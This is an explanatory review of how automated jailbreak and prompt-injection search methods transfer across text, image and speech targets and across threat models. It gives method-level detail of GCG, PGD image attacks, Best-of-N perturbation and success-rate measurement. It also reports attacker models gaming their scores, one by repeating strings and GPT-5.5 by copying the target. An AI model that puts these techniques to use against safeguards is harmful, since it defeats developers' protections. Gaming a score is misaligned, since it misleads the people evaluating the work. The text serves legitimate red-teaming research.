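# Transfer of adversarial search methods across modalities and threat models

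## What an attack search does and what it means for one to transfer

Adversarial search methods are automatic procedures for finding inputs that make an AI system fail. Each method generates candidate inputs, measures how the system responds, and uses the measurements to generate better candidates. Developers use these methods in red teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. The target is the whole product under attack, including any filters and tools around the model. Many current methods began as attacks on chatbots, where failure means giving help that the developer trained the chatbot to refuse.

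Suppose a security team has software that reliably breaks chatbots, and its company is about to release a speech assistant and a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands). The team can run the same software on the new products. If it finds no attacks, either the products are robust or the search does not suit them, and the success rate is zero either way. To tell which explanation is right, the team needs to know something about how well attack searches transfer from one kind of target to another.

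The team's software is a harness made up of an attacker, a connection to the target, a scorer that rates each attempt, and a budget. Microsoft's open-source harness PyRIT keeps such parts separate. *PyRIT* (2024) describes converters that re-encode a prompt, scorers that may be simple rules or language models, and an orchestrator that joins the parts into an attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that PyRIT includes several ready-made chatbot attacks and scorers for multimodal outputs. A design like this makes it easy to swap the target, but the search may still depend on things that only a chatbot provides.

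### The search loop

Most automated attacks run the same four-step loop, and each step needs something from the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls the steps propose, score, select and update.

In the propose step, the method generates one or more candidate inputs. This requires a channel that the attacker can write to and that delivers each candidate intact. For example, an attacker can send a string of stray punctuation to a chatbot unchanged, but can't say it aloud to a speech assistant.

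To score, the harness runs the target on the candidate and rates the result. The scorer may be a second language model acting as judge, or a check of the environment, such as whether a file has disappeared. It may also be a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, uses the common form

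L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where x is the attacker's string, c is the rest of the prompt, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens (word fragments) of the desired output. The loss is small when the model gives that output a high probability.

A loss reflects small improvements in an attack that a record of success or failure misses. Nasr and colleagues found that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the search into random guessing, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both score zero. To fix this, they had a separate critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and they showed the rating and the target's output to the model that wrote the next candidates. A coding agent that either deletes a directory or doesn't is a clear example of the problem.

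The selection step keeps the promising candidates, which works only if their scores are comparable. Many targets draw their responses partly at random, so one lucky response can promote a poor candidate. The update step then changes whatever generates the proposals: the current string, the pool of past attempts, or the weights of an attacking model. Repeating these steps requires many queries and a target that returns to the same starting state each time. GCG, a gradient-based text attack, tunes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues allowed their own evolutionary search 800 queries per case. A query is one message when the target is a chatbot, but it can be a whole episode of reading, planning and tool calls when the target is an agent.

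The loop also optimises the score, even when the score doesn't match what the attacker wanted. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, their attacking model could choose both the prompt and the phrase the target had to produce. It learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to echo repetition. This raised the score without showing whether the defence worked. A team that moves a harness to a new target therefore has to check the scorer again, even if it worked on the old one.

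### Families of search method

Gradient-guided methods calculate how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and edit the input accordingly. They need the model's weights. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text versions have to replace whole tokens, and Nasr and colleagues consider them still unreliable. Many gradient-guided methods exist nonetheless. *Claudini* collects more than 30 existing attacks, most of them related to GCG.

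Random and evolutionary methods need only a score for each candidate. They make random changes to candidates or recombine them, then keep whichever score best. Nasr and colleagues' version uses a language model to suggest the changes and stores the best candidates in a grid sorted by length and diversity, so that the candidates do not all become variations on one idea.

In another family of methods, a language model reads the last attempt and the response, then rewrites the attack in ordinary language. PAIR is the usual template. These methods need a response that the attacking model can read and use to improve the next attempt. They overlap with evolutionary search because a language model can also generate the mutations, as in the grid method.

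Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights by rewarding it for attempts that succeed. For each test case, Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts each and updated the attacker from the results. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to attack across many environments while the defending models trained against it. This took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Training on that scale is very expensive, but what the attacker learns stays in its weights and can be used against the next target.

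### Targets and threat models

The modality of an input or output is its form, such as text, image, speech, code or a robot's movement. A threat model is a description of what the attacker can see and change, what resources they can use, and what counts as success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks similarly, by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Either the modality or the threat model can change without the other.

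White-box attackers have the model's weights and gradients, while black-box attackers have only its responses. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers by whether they also see the probabilities behind the output. A harness that scores by loss stops working when those probabilities are hidden.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim of someone else, who tries to divert the model from the user's task by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that it reads. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct" for a user who tries to override the developer's instructions. Their indirect attacker may edit only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, sometimes within a fixed format or length. These limits rule out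 most of what a chatbot attacker does with free text.

A refusal-trained chatbot fails when it gives a useful answer to a forbidden request. A filter is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not, and it fails when it gives the wrong label. An attacker who gets past the filter still has to defeat the model it protects. For an image generator, the scorer has to examine a picture, and a filter may block the prompt, the picture or both. Code agents and other agents that use tools fail through actions, such as running a destructive command or sending private data to a stranger.

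The move to the coding agent is therefore the harder of the two for the security team, even though the agent reads and writes text as a chatbot does. Under prompt injection, the attacker no longer writes the user's message. Checking for a refusal is also useless, because the user asked for something harmless and the agent has no reason to refuse.

### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" has at least three meanings in this field. In prompt transfer, an attack input found on one target works on another. In method transfer, a search method built for one setting finds new attacks when run in another. In trained-attacker transfer, a model trained to attack in some environments succeeds in environments it was not trained in.

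Early research on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, dealt mainly with prompt transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from image classifiers in 2014 to chatbots. The attacker optimises an input on a surrogate model they can inspect, then tries it on the real target. The formal vocabulary still reflects this history. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as "direct" if the attacker built it on the target itself and "transfer" if the attacker built it on another system. By that definition, a team that reruns its chatbot search on a speech assistant is making a direct attack, and the definitions don't cover whether the search method transferred.

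A search method can transfer to new models even when the prompts it finds do not. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradients to optimise an image against each of 30 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The search always broke the model it was attacking, in fewer than 500 steps, but the finished images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision component or the same language component.

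Prompts can also transfer to models on which the search method that found them cannot run. GCG suffixes optimised on open models jailbroke commercial chatbots, whose secret weights meant that GCG could not get the gradients it needs.

Trained attackers fit neither pattern. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, but the attacks did not reliably carry over. The final GPT-Red nevertheless found new attacks in scenarios outside its training. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against defenders that did not improve. Each of these attackers did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and worse against others, although the training procedure could be repeated against any defender.

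A method can also transfer across tasks. The agents in *Claudini* developed their algorithms on three small models by trying to force them to output randomly chosen tokens. The best algorithm then succeeded in every test of a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist such attacks. The best existing method reached 82% after tuning. Both the task and the model changed, but the change was fairly small, since the attacker still had white-box access and a text channel, and the injection only had to make the model print one fixed word.

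Replaying old jailbreaks on a new product tests only whether those prompts transfer. If they all fail, that is weak evidence that the product is robust, because a new search may still find prompts that work.

### Measuring transfer

A success rate on the new target does not show how well a method transferred. A rate of 40% may be close to the best anyone could do, or it may be far below it. A fair measurement has three arms, run on the same test cases with the same budget: no attack, the reused method, and a specialised attacker, meaning a search whose proposals, scorer or knowledge were built for this kind of target. Let a₀, aᵣ and aₛ be their attack success rates, each the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal within the budget. Then

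recovered share = (aᵣ − a₀) / (aₛ − a₀).

"Recovered share" is a convenient name, not an established term. Suppose the success rate is 10% with no attack, 40% with the reused method and 70% with the specialised attacker. The reused method gains 30 points over no attack and the specialised attacker gains 60, so the recovered share is 30/60, or one half. The ratio can be negative, and it exceeds 1 when the reused method beats the specialised attacker. If the specialised attacker gains nothing, the ratio is undefined, and the experiment has not shown that any attack works. Rates of 1%, 2% and 3% also give one half, but on a hundred cases each step is a single success, so the raw rates belong beside the ratio.

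Published studies seldom supply all three arms. *Claudini* comes close in its attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that works as a filter. On 40 held-out harmful queries, with equal computing power per attack, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time, and an algorithm that the agents had developed against this filter succeeded 80% of the time. If the filter lets none of the queries through without an attack, the recovered share is 0.59, and any higher no-attack rate would lower it. The computing power counted per attack also excludes the 100 rounds spent developing the specialised algorithm against this filter, which the older method did not have.

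Small changes to the arms move the result a long way, as the invented example shows:

| Change to the experiment | No attack | Reused | Specialised | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 70% | 0.50 |
| No-attack arm gets the full number of tries | 30% | 40% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Specialised attacker is poorly tuned | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Reused method gets extra tries | 10% | 60% | 70% | 0.83 |

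The no-attack arm is the easiest to get wrong, because researchers often send each plain request once but allow the attack dozens of tries. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. By their stricter scorer, none succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries at an ordinary sampling setting. An informal check by hand lowered that to about 42%. On a different set of requests, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% by repeating each plain request 50 times at an unusually random setting, compared with 88% for the best published jailbreak. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly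 comparable, but the jailbreak's advantage looks small.

Unequal budgets can also distort a comparison between two attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31%, but the first method could pick its best from 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack beat a fixed role-play template by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but lost by 16% to 66% when each had at most five responses. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses does not explain the whole swing. Attacks with equal response counts can still use different amounts of computation, since some call several other models for every query they send. Reporting success at several budgets is safer than choosing one.

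Scorer error is more complicated because some of it cancels. Suppose a scorer recognises a fraction T of real successes and wrongly accepts a fraction F of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a true rate a is measured, on average, as F + (T − F)a. If T and F are the same in all three arms, the added F cancels in both differences in the recovered share, and the factor T − F cancels when one difference is divided by the other. For example, a scorer with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 turns true rates of 10%, 40% and 70% into measured rates of 27%, 48% and 69%, and the recovered share is still one half.

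Comparisons between attack methods become misleading when the scorer errs more for one method than for another, as can happen when every non-refusal counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, it succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time under the scorer that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed merely translated the request back into English. Under the looser scorer, a reused method of this kind could appear to outperform any method designed for the setting.

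Better scorers exist for text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers with human labels, and two that break the judgement into parts agreed with the labels most closely. On a set of responses without open refusals, a scorer that asks a model for one overall verdict had a precision of 64.7%, so people rejected more than a third of the successes it reported. The paper's two test sets were both in English, and neither involved an agent's actions.

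For a coding agent, the team can check directly whether the forbidden command ran. This avoids most of the judge's mistakes, but the search again gets only a yes-or-no signal, which gives it little guidance. The harness may therefore need two scorers, a graded one to guide the attack and a strict one to count successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the same separation for chatbots, so that an attack cannot raise its final score by exploiting the judge that guided it.

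## Search guided by gradients, in text and in images

Gradient-guided methods need a score that varies smoothly with the input. Whether a jailbreak succeeded is a yes-or-no matter, so they optimise a substitute.

### Forcing a chosen output

The usual substitute is the loss L(x) given earlier, known as the token-forcing loss. The attacker has to pick the desired output in advance. For a jailbreak, this is typically a short agreeable opening, in the hope that a model that starts to comply will continue. For a prompt injection, it may be the exact words the attacker wants the model to produce.

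The model doesn't have to generate anything while the search runs. The harness appends the chosen output to the prompt, and one pass through the model gives the probability of each output token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, and the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. If a change to the input raises the second probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.8. This makes the improvement measurable, even though the model would still produce the full output only 16% of the time. A backward pass through the same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

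### One step of GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a suffix to the prompt and improves the suffix by swapping one token at a time. A 20-token suffix and a 160,000-token vocabulary allow about 3.2 million single swaps, far too many to test at every step.

The gradient shortens the list. GCG represents each position in the suffix as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. If gᵤ and gᵥ are the gradient entries for tokens u and v at some position, then replacing u with v changes the loss by roughly

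ΔL ≈ gᵥ − gᵤ.

With the default settings that *Claudini* lists, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every position and every token.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Build 512 candidates, each of which swaps one randomly chosen position for a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 and keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

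GCG has to test candidate swaps because the gradient estimate holds only for very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. It uses the gradient to choose which swaps to test, then uses the test results to choose which one to make. This is why it needs so many evaluations even though it has full access to the model.

### Small steps in pixels

An image doesn't have this problem, since a pixel can become slightly brighter. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, use the same token-forcing loss as text attacks and update the perturbation δ, the pattern added to the image, by

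δ ← δ − α · sign(∂L/∂δ).

Each step changes every pixel value by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value is now too far from the original image, the method moves it back to the limit, which is the "projected" part. Lin and colleagues set α to 2/255 and the limit to 32/255 of the full brightness range. Each step updates the whole image with one forward and one backward pass, without testing a batch of candidates. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads images and text, the loss fell from 0.49 after 100 steps to 0.075 after 300 and 0.007 after 900.

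*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient-guided search in text and in images on the Chameleon family of models. With the same objective, the image attacks beat the text attacks and needed a third of the computing power, although they optimised 50 times as many input tokens.

Some text attacks are designed to get the same benefit by making text temporarily continuous. One of them, ADC, lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. ADC was the most useful component in the experiment described next.

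### Improving a search on one task and using it on another

Testing whether a search method transfers is hard because most methods contain assumptions about their first target. *Claudini* avoids much of this difficulty because its agents developed their algorithms on random ten-token sequences. These sequences have no meaning to exploit, so in principle an algorithm can do well only by searching well. The agents used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and the attacker controlled the whole prompt, which was 15 tokens long.

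The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6. In each round it read the existing code and results, wrote a new search algorithm, and ran it on five random targets with a budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. It did this for 100 rounds, switching to the next model when progress stalled. It started with a library of 33 published attacks and their scores. The researchers had removed anything specific to jailbreaking from these attacks, such as penalties for refusal phrases or rewards from a judge, leaving only the optimisers. For comparison, they took 25 of the better attacks and tuned each over 100 trials with Optuna, a program that adjusts settings automatically.

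The best tuned attack reached a loss of 1.41 on the Qwen development targets, and the agent's best algorithm, v82, reached 0.12. The published algorithms average the loss over the ten tokens, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 24% and 89% per token. On new random targets and five models, two of which the agent had never used, v82 averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack and 4.43 for plain GCG. The improvement was uneven across models, and on Llama-2-7B v82 did slightly worse than plain GCG (4.49 against 4.15), even though the agent had spent 44 rounds on that model.

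To test prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the researchers used 50 held-out instructions for ordinary tasks and placed an injection with a 20-token optimised suffix in the data. With 10¹⁸ operations per attack, v82 succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned older attack succeeded in 82%. An algorithm written by another agent, Kimi K2.6, also reached 100%, and the best proper algorithm from GPT-5.5 reached 92%. Attacks on the smaller 8B version had a tenth of the budget and succeeded a little less often, with Kimi's algorithm reaching 92% and Opus's 84%.

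The 82% is also a case of method transfer, because the researchers had tuned the older attacks on Qwen with random targets and one of them still broke a hardened model that often. Better searching added the other 18 points. The experiment had no specialised attacker, but none could have beaten 100%, so the recovered share for v82 is at least 1 relative to any specialised attacker that improves on no attack.

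This is strong evidence for transfer between tasks that have the same form. In both tasks, the attacker wanted an exact output, so the loss measured the real goal. The 70B test was fairly easy, though, because the model had to print only one fixed word, and in the published examples the injection included a plain-language request for it before the suffix. The attacks also fed token IDs directly into the model. Some of the suffixes would break into different tokens if converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only plant text in an email might do worse.

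GPT-5.5 lowered the loss without improving the search. The input was longer than the target, so the model's algorithm could start with the target copied into the input. Its loss on new random targets was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for v82. On Meta-SecAlign, however, the same algorithm did worse than the best tuned older attack. A team that picks its search method by its score on a practice task could easily choose the wrong one.

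The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. When they started with only GCG, Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 instead of 1.06. Both had internet access, which Opus used to find one more published attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. The general method that transferred, v82, was largely a recombination of what people had already learned about optimising text. It combines two variants of ADC with a gradient-scaling trick from another attack, followed by a great deal of tuning. Agents that worked directly on a safety filter also beat the older attacks there, and *Claudini* proposes such agent-run attacks as a minimum test for new defences.

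### Text and image attacks on the same models

When a model accepts images as well as text, an attacker can search over either input, and neither is consistently more vulnerable. Lin and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with PGD images on five such models, using 100 harmful instructions. They also tested FORCE, their own version of PGD, which steers the search away from features that only the source model responds to.

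| Target | GCG suffix | PGD image | FORCE image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | 53% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 34% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 11% |

The order reverses between InstructBLIP and Llama-3.2-Vision. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data and safety training may explain this. But the table measures prompt transfer, since nobody ran either search on these five targets. The suffixes came from Mistral-7B and the images from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The suffixes did best on the target built on Mistral, and the PGD images did best on InstructBLIP, whose language model belongs to the same Vicuna family as LLaVA-1.5's. The reversal may therefore partly reflect which source model each target is more closely related to.

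The image attacks also had up to 100 different images per request. With only one image, PGD's success rate on InstructBLIP was 53%, the same as GCG's. If GCG had only one suffix per request, its apparent disadvantage on that model comes from having fewer tries. A team testing a model with image input should search both text and images rather than use this table to choose one.

### Why finished images rarely carry over

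Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to make their images work on other models by optimising a single image against several models at once, which had helped with other kinds of attack. They used three groups of eight models. Each image broke every model in its group, in about as many steps as it took to break a single model, but failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers tested how similar two models have to be for an image optimised on one to work on the other. A judge rated how harmful and helpful the answers were, and an image scored about 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. On models with the same starting weights but additional training data, it scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. Training the original model for three passes through its data instead of one lowered the score to about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. The image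 had no effect on a version trained in two stages instead of one. Attacking eight very similar models together produced images that worked well on most closely related models, but an outside attacker seldom has eight near-copies of a commercial product.

Lin and colleagues' rates of 61% and 84% look hard to reconcile with this. The number of tries explains some of the difference, and weak targets may explain more. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that, without any attack, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral complied with 80% of the harmful requests in one test set and 21% in another.

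Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by where an attack enters the model. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the second stores its internal representation in a randomly rotated form. A change to the input affects both equally. A change made directly to the first network's representation has a different effect on the second, because the rotation has moved the direction that matters. The ratio of the two effects is

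R = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the old direction and the new one. In a representation with H dimensions, R averages zero and its typical size is about √(2/πH). With 4,096 dimensions, only about 1% of the effect remains, and it is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

On this account, an image resembles a change to the representation. Many vision-language models use a projector to translate image features into the language model's internal space, and each model learns its own translation. Gupta and colleagues supported this account with two experiments. In the first, they used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. The suffixes transferred to the other 14 models with success rates from 0 to 100%, and seemed to transfer better when the language model was the same. In the second, they bypassed the projector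 and optimised the image's representation directly against the language model, and those attacks also transferred.

The theory fits the text results well, but it doesn't predict which images different models would respond to alike. Pixels are also an input that all the models share, so by the first half of the argument, a change to the pixels should transfer between any two models that compute the same function. If it doesn't, the models must respond differently to these unusual images.

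Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that the search has too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while a 512-by-512 colour image has about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. So many images satisfy the loss on one model that the search is unlikely to find one that also works on others. This would explain why eight models were as easy to break as one. If it is right, restricting the images should help attacks transfer.

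### Images that do carry over

Cui and colleagues tested that prediction in 2026 with an attack called UltraBreak. At each step they randomly moved, rotated and rescaled the image, so that only patterns that survive such changes could lower the loss. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting images contained shapes that look like writing, which many models learn to read in training. These restrictions make the loss jagged, which makes the search harder. To smooth the loss, they rewarded outputs close in meaning to the target output instead of requiring its exact tokens.

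They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on other models. The attack also used a text instruction that told the model how to begin its answer, so the image doesn't deserve all the credit. On a common set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the average success rates on four other open models separate the contributions:

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 6% |
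| Text instruction, no optimised image | 26% |
| With an unrestricted image | 30% |
| With a restricted image, exact-token loss | 40% |
| With a restricted image, meaning-based loss | 58% |

The unrestricted image added almost nothing to the text instruction, which agrees with the earlier failures. The full method added about 32 points on average, but the gain varied widely between models. On LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the text instruction alone succeeded 91% of the time and the image raised this to 93%, while on Qwen2.5-VL the rate rose from under 1% to 36%. Three small commercial models were harder to break. Their average rate rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with one, on a set of requests from which Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful.

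FORCE helped much less against the hardest targets in its own tests. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but that is relative to a very low starting rate. On the 100 instructions in the table above, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each went from 1% to 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 10%.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. It shows that two successful adversarial images for the same request can be joined by a curved path of other successful images. All 21 images sampled along one such path worked, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same endpoints. An attacker can therefore search along the path for images that are also likely to work on other models. Images made with Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma-3-12B, where plain requests succeeded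 about 5% of the time. The rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 42% and 47%.

To make these images, Zhang and colleagues used the source model and two small classifiers trained for each target on its responses to other jailbreak images. One classifier predicted whether the target would answer, and the other whether the answer would be harmful. The search then used the classifiers' gradients in place of the target's. The attack is therefore partly a new search on each target, and it needs many queries before it begins. FORCE images, which use no such classifiers, reached 66% and 75% on the same two open models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The classifiers and the path together therefore added only about four points on those models. It isn't clear why FORCE did so much better in these tests than in Lin and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL.

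The older finding still holds for ordinary PGD, which works when run separately on each open model but usually produces images that fail on other models. It no longer supports the broader conclusion that vision-language models resist transferred images. If a team tries a few PGD images from an open model on its own product and sees no effect, it has tested only the weakest version of the attack.

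### What gradient search needs from a target

Gradient-guided search first requires access to the model's weights, which a developer testing its own model has. An outsider needs a substitute, either another model or classifiers trained on the target's responses, and the result depends on how closely the substitute matches the target.

Gradient-guided search also needs a differentiable path from the attacker's input to the loss, which some models lack. Chameleon, for example, turns each image into discrete tokens, and a small change in a pixel usually leaves the tokens unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. An ordinary PGD attack would therefore fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Rando and colleagues replaced the tokenization step with a continuous approximation during the search, and the resulting images made the models give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. The defence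 that held up in their tests was trained to recognise harmful internal states. It worked against the images even though it was trained only on text attacks.

Finally, the attacker needs a target output that represents the real goal, and a poor choice can make an otherwise sound attack fail. Cui and colleagues reran an older image attack that optimises towards a collection of insulting sentences. On Qwen2-VL, the model whose gradients the attack used, the image reduced compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 1% on one test set, so encouraging insults evidently doesn't encourage useful answers. The loss can also understate how well an attack works. Gupta and colleagues found that some successful suffixes produced harmful answers that looked nothing like the target output.

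Finding such an output is easy when the attacker wants one word, as in *Claudini*, and harder when the target model takes actions. Researchers have run GCG against code agents and gradient attacks against models that control robots, but in both cases they had to decide before the search which tokens or movements would count as the harmful action. A coding agent can delete a directory with many different commands, and it may read several files before it issues any of them, so a loss that rewards one command at one moment will miss most of the ways the agent could fail.

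## Repeated random variation of a request in text, images and speech

Best-of-N jailbreaking needs neither the model's weights nor a target output chosen in advance. Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). The harness randomly changes a harmful request, sends it to the target and grades the answer. It repeats this until an answer is graded harmful or the budget of N samples runs out. Of the four steps in the search loop, the method uses only proposing and scoring. It doesn't select promising candidates or learn from them, so each sample is independent of the earlier ones.

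### One loop, three kinds of variation

Hughes and colleagues ran this loop on models that take text, images and speech. They redesigned only the random variation for each type of input. The 159 harmful requests, from a public test set called HarmBench, stayed the same, as did the grader, GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions. They checked by hand every answer the grader flagged.

For text, the program scrambled letters within words, switched capitals at random and altered a few characters. For images, it drew the request as words in a picture, accompanied by a fixed text instruction to follow the image, and varied the font, colours, size and layout. For speech, people recorded the requests, and the program varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound. The variations were meant to leave the request understandable.

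These are the success rates with up to 7,200 samples per request:

| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | No speech input |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

Every model was harder to break with images than with text, but both Gemini models were about ten points easier to break with speech than with text. GPT-4o was harder to break with speech, so a developer could not have predicted the speech result from the text result. The speech figure for GPT-4o comes from a separate real-time version of the model.

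The image rates may be lower because the models handle images more safely or because the image variations were a weaker attack. Testing a stronger attack on the same models helps to separate these explanations. Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with an optimised prefix, an opening passage (read aloud in the speech tests) that makes a model more likely to comply. If the combined attack stands in for a specialised attacker and the no-attack rate is zero, the share recovered by random variation alone for GPT-4o at 6,000 samples is 86.2/96.9, or 0.89, in text and 54.1/81.8, or 0.66, in images. For Gemini Pro in speech, it is 0.68. These shares are upper limits. Random variation alone seems to have missed more in images than in text, so the lower image rate partly reflects a weaker attack.

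### Variation compared with plain repetition

As a baseline, Hughes and colleagues sent each unmodified request 500 times and compared the results with those from 500 randomly varied versions. In text, the variations raised the success rate 3.5-fold on two models and 22-fold on a third. For Gemini Pro, the rate rose from about 7% to 24%. In speech, the rate was 3 times higher for GPT-4o and 4.75 times higher for Gemini Pro.

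The unvaried image never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper reports a 56% success rate for varied images after 500 samples, but this is presumably an error, because the rate for the same model after 7,200 samples was only 33%.

Success still depends heavily on chance. When the researchers sent successful inputs again, the inputs worked only 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in speech. The method therefore shows that a model can fail on a request, but it seldom produces a prompt that works reliably. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers, lowered the text success rates by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. On most models, varying the input was still enough to find many failures.

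### Failed searches for better speech attacks

Hughes and colleagues discovered the method while looking for ways to attack speech models, and they describe many other attempts that failed. Changing one property of the recording, such as its pitch, raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. They then looked for a single combination of sound settings that would work on many requests. The best combination from a systematic search succeeded on 5% of requests to Gemini Flash and 8% to Gemini Pro. A greedy search, which added one change at a time, improved results on the 60 requests it was tuned on but not on new ones. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES showed no steady improvement. Morse code failed because the models recognized only beeps.

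Most of these searches had a harder goal than Best-of-N, which can use different settings for every request and needs each to work only once. Their failure therefore doesn't prove that a guided search for one request at a time would fail too, though another experiment suggests that it would struggle. On Gemini Flash, replaying a successful recording worked about 15% of the time. Applying the same settings again produced a file that sounded identical but had a slightly different waveform, and it worked about 10% of the time. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered the rate to about 2%.

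Guided search works when small changes to a good candidate tend to produce other good ones. In these tests, small changes mostly made candidates worse, so random sampling lost little by skipping the selection and update steps.

This simplicity also makes the method easy to transfer between modalities. It needs a way to vary the input without losing its meaning, a grader, and a target that accepts many queries, but no gradients, graded scores or attacking model that can interpret refusals. The type of target can be just as easy to change. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the loop to a language model used as a filter, and counts each "allow" verdict as a success.

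### The scaling law

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of samples roughly according to a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each combination of model and modality. Under this law, every tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, 10^(−b).

For GPT-4o with text, the success rate was 49.4% at 100 samples and 74.4% at 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.706 and 0.296, so a tenfold increase in samples multiplies the logarithm by 0.42, and b is about 0.38. Another tenfold increase gives 0.296 × 0.42 = 0.124, or a success rate of 88.3%, and the measured rate at 10,000 samples was 88.7%.

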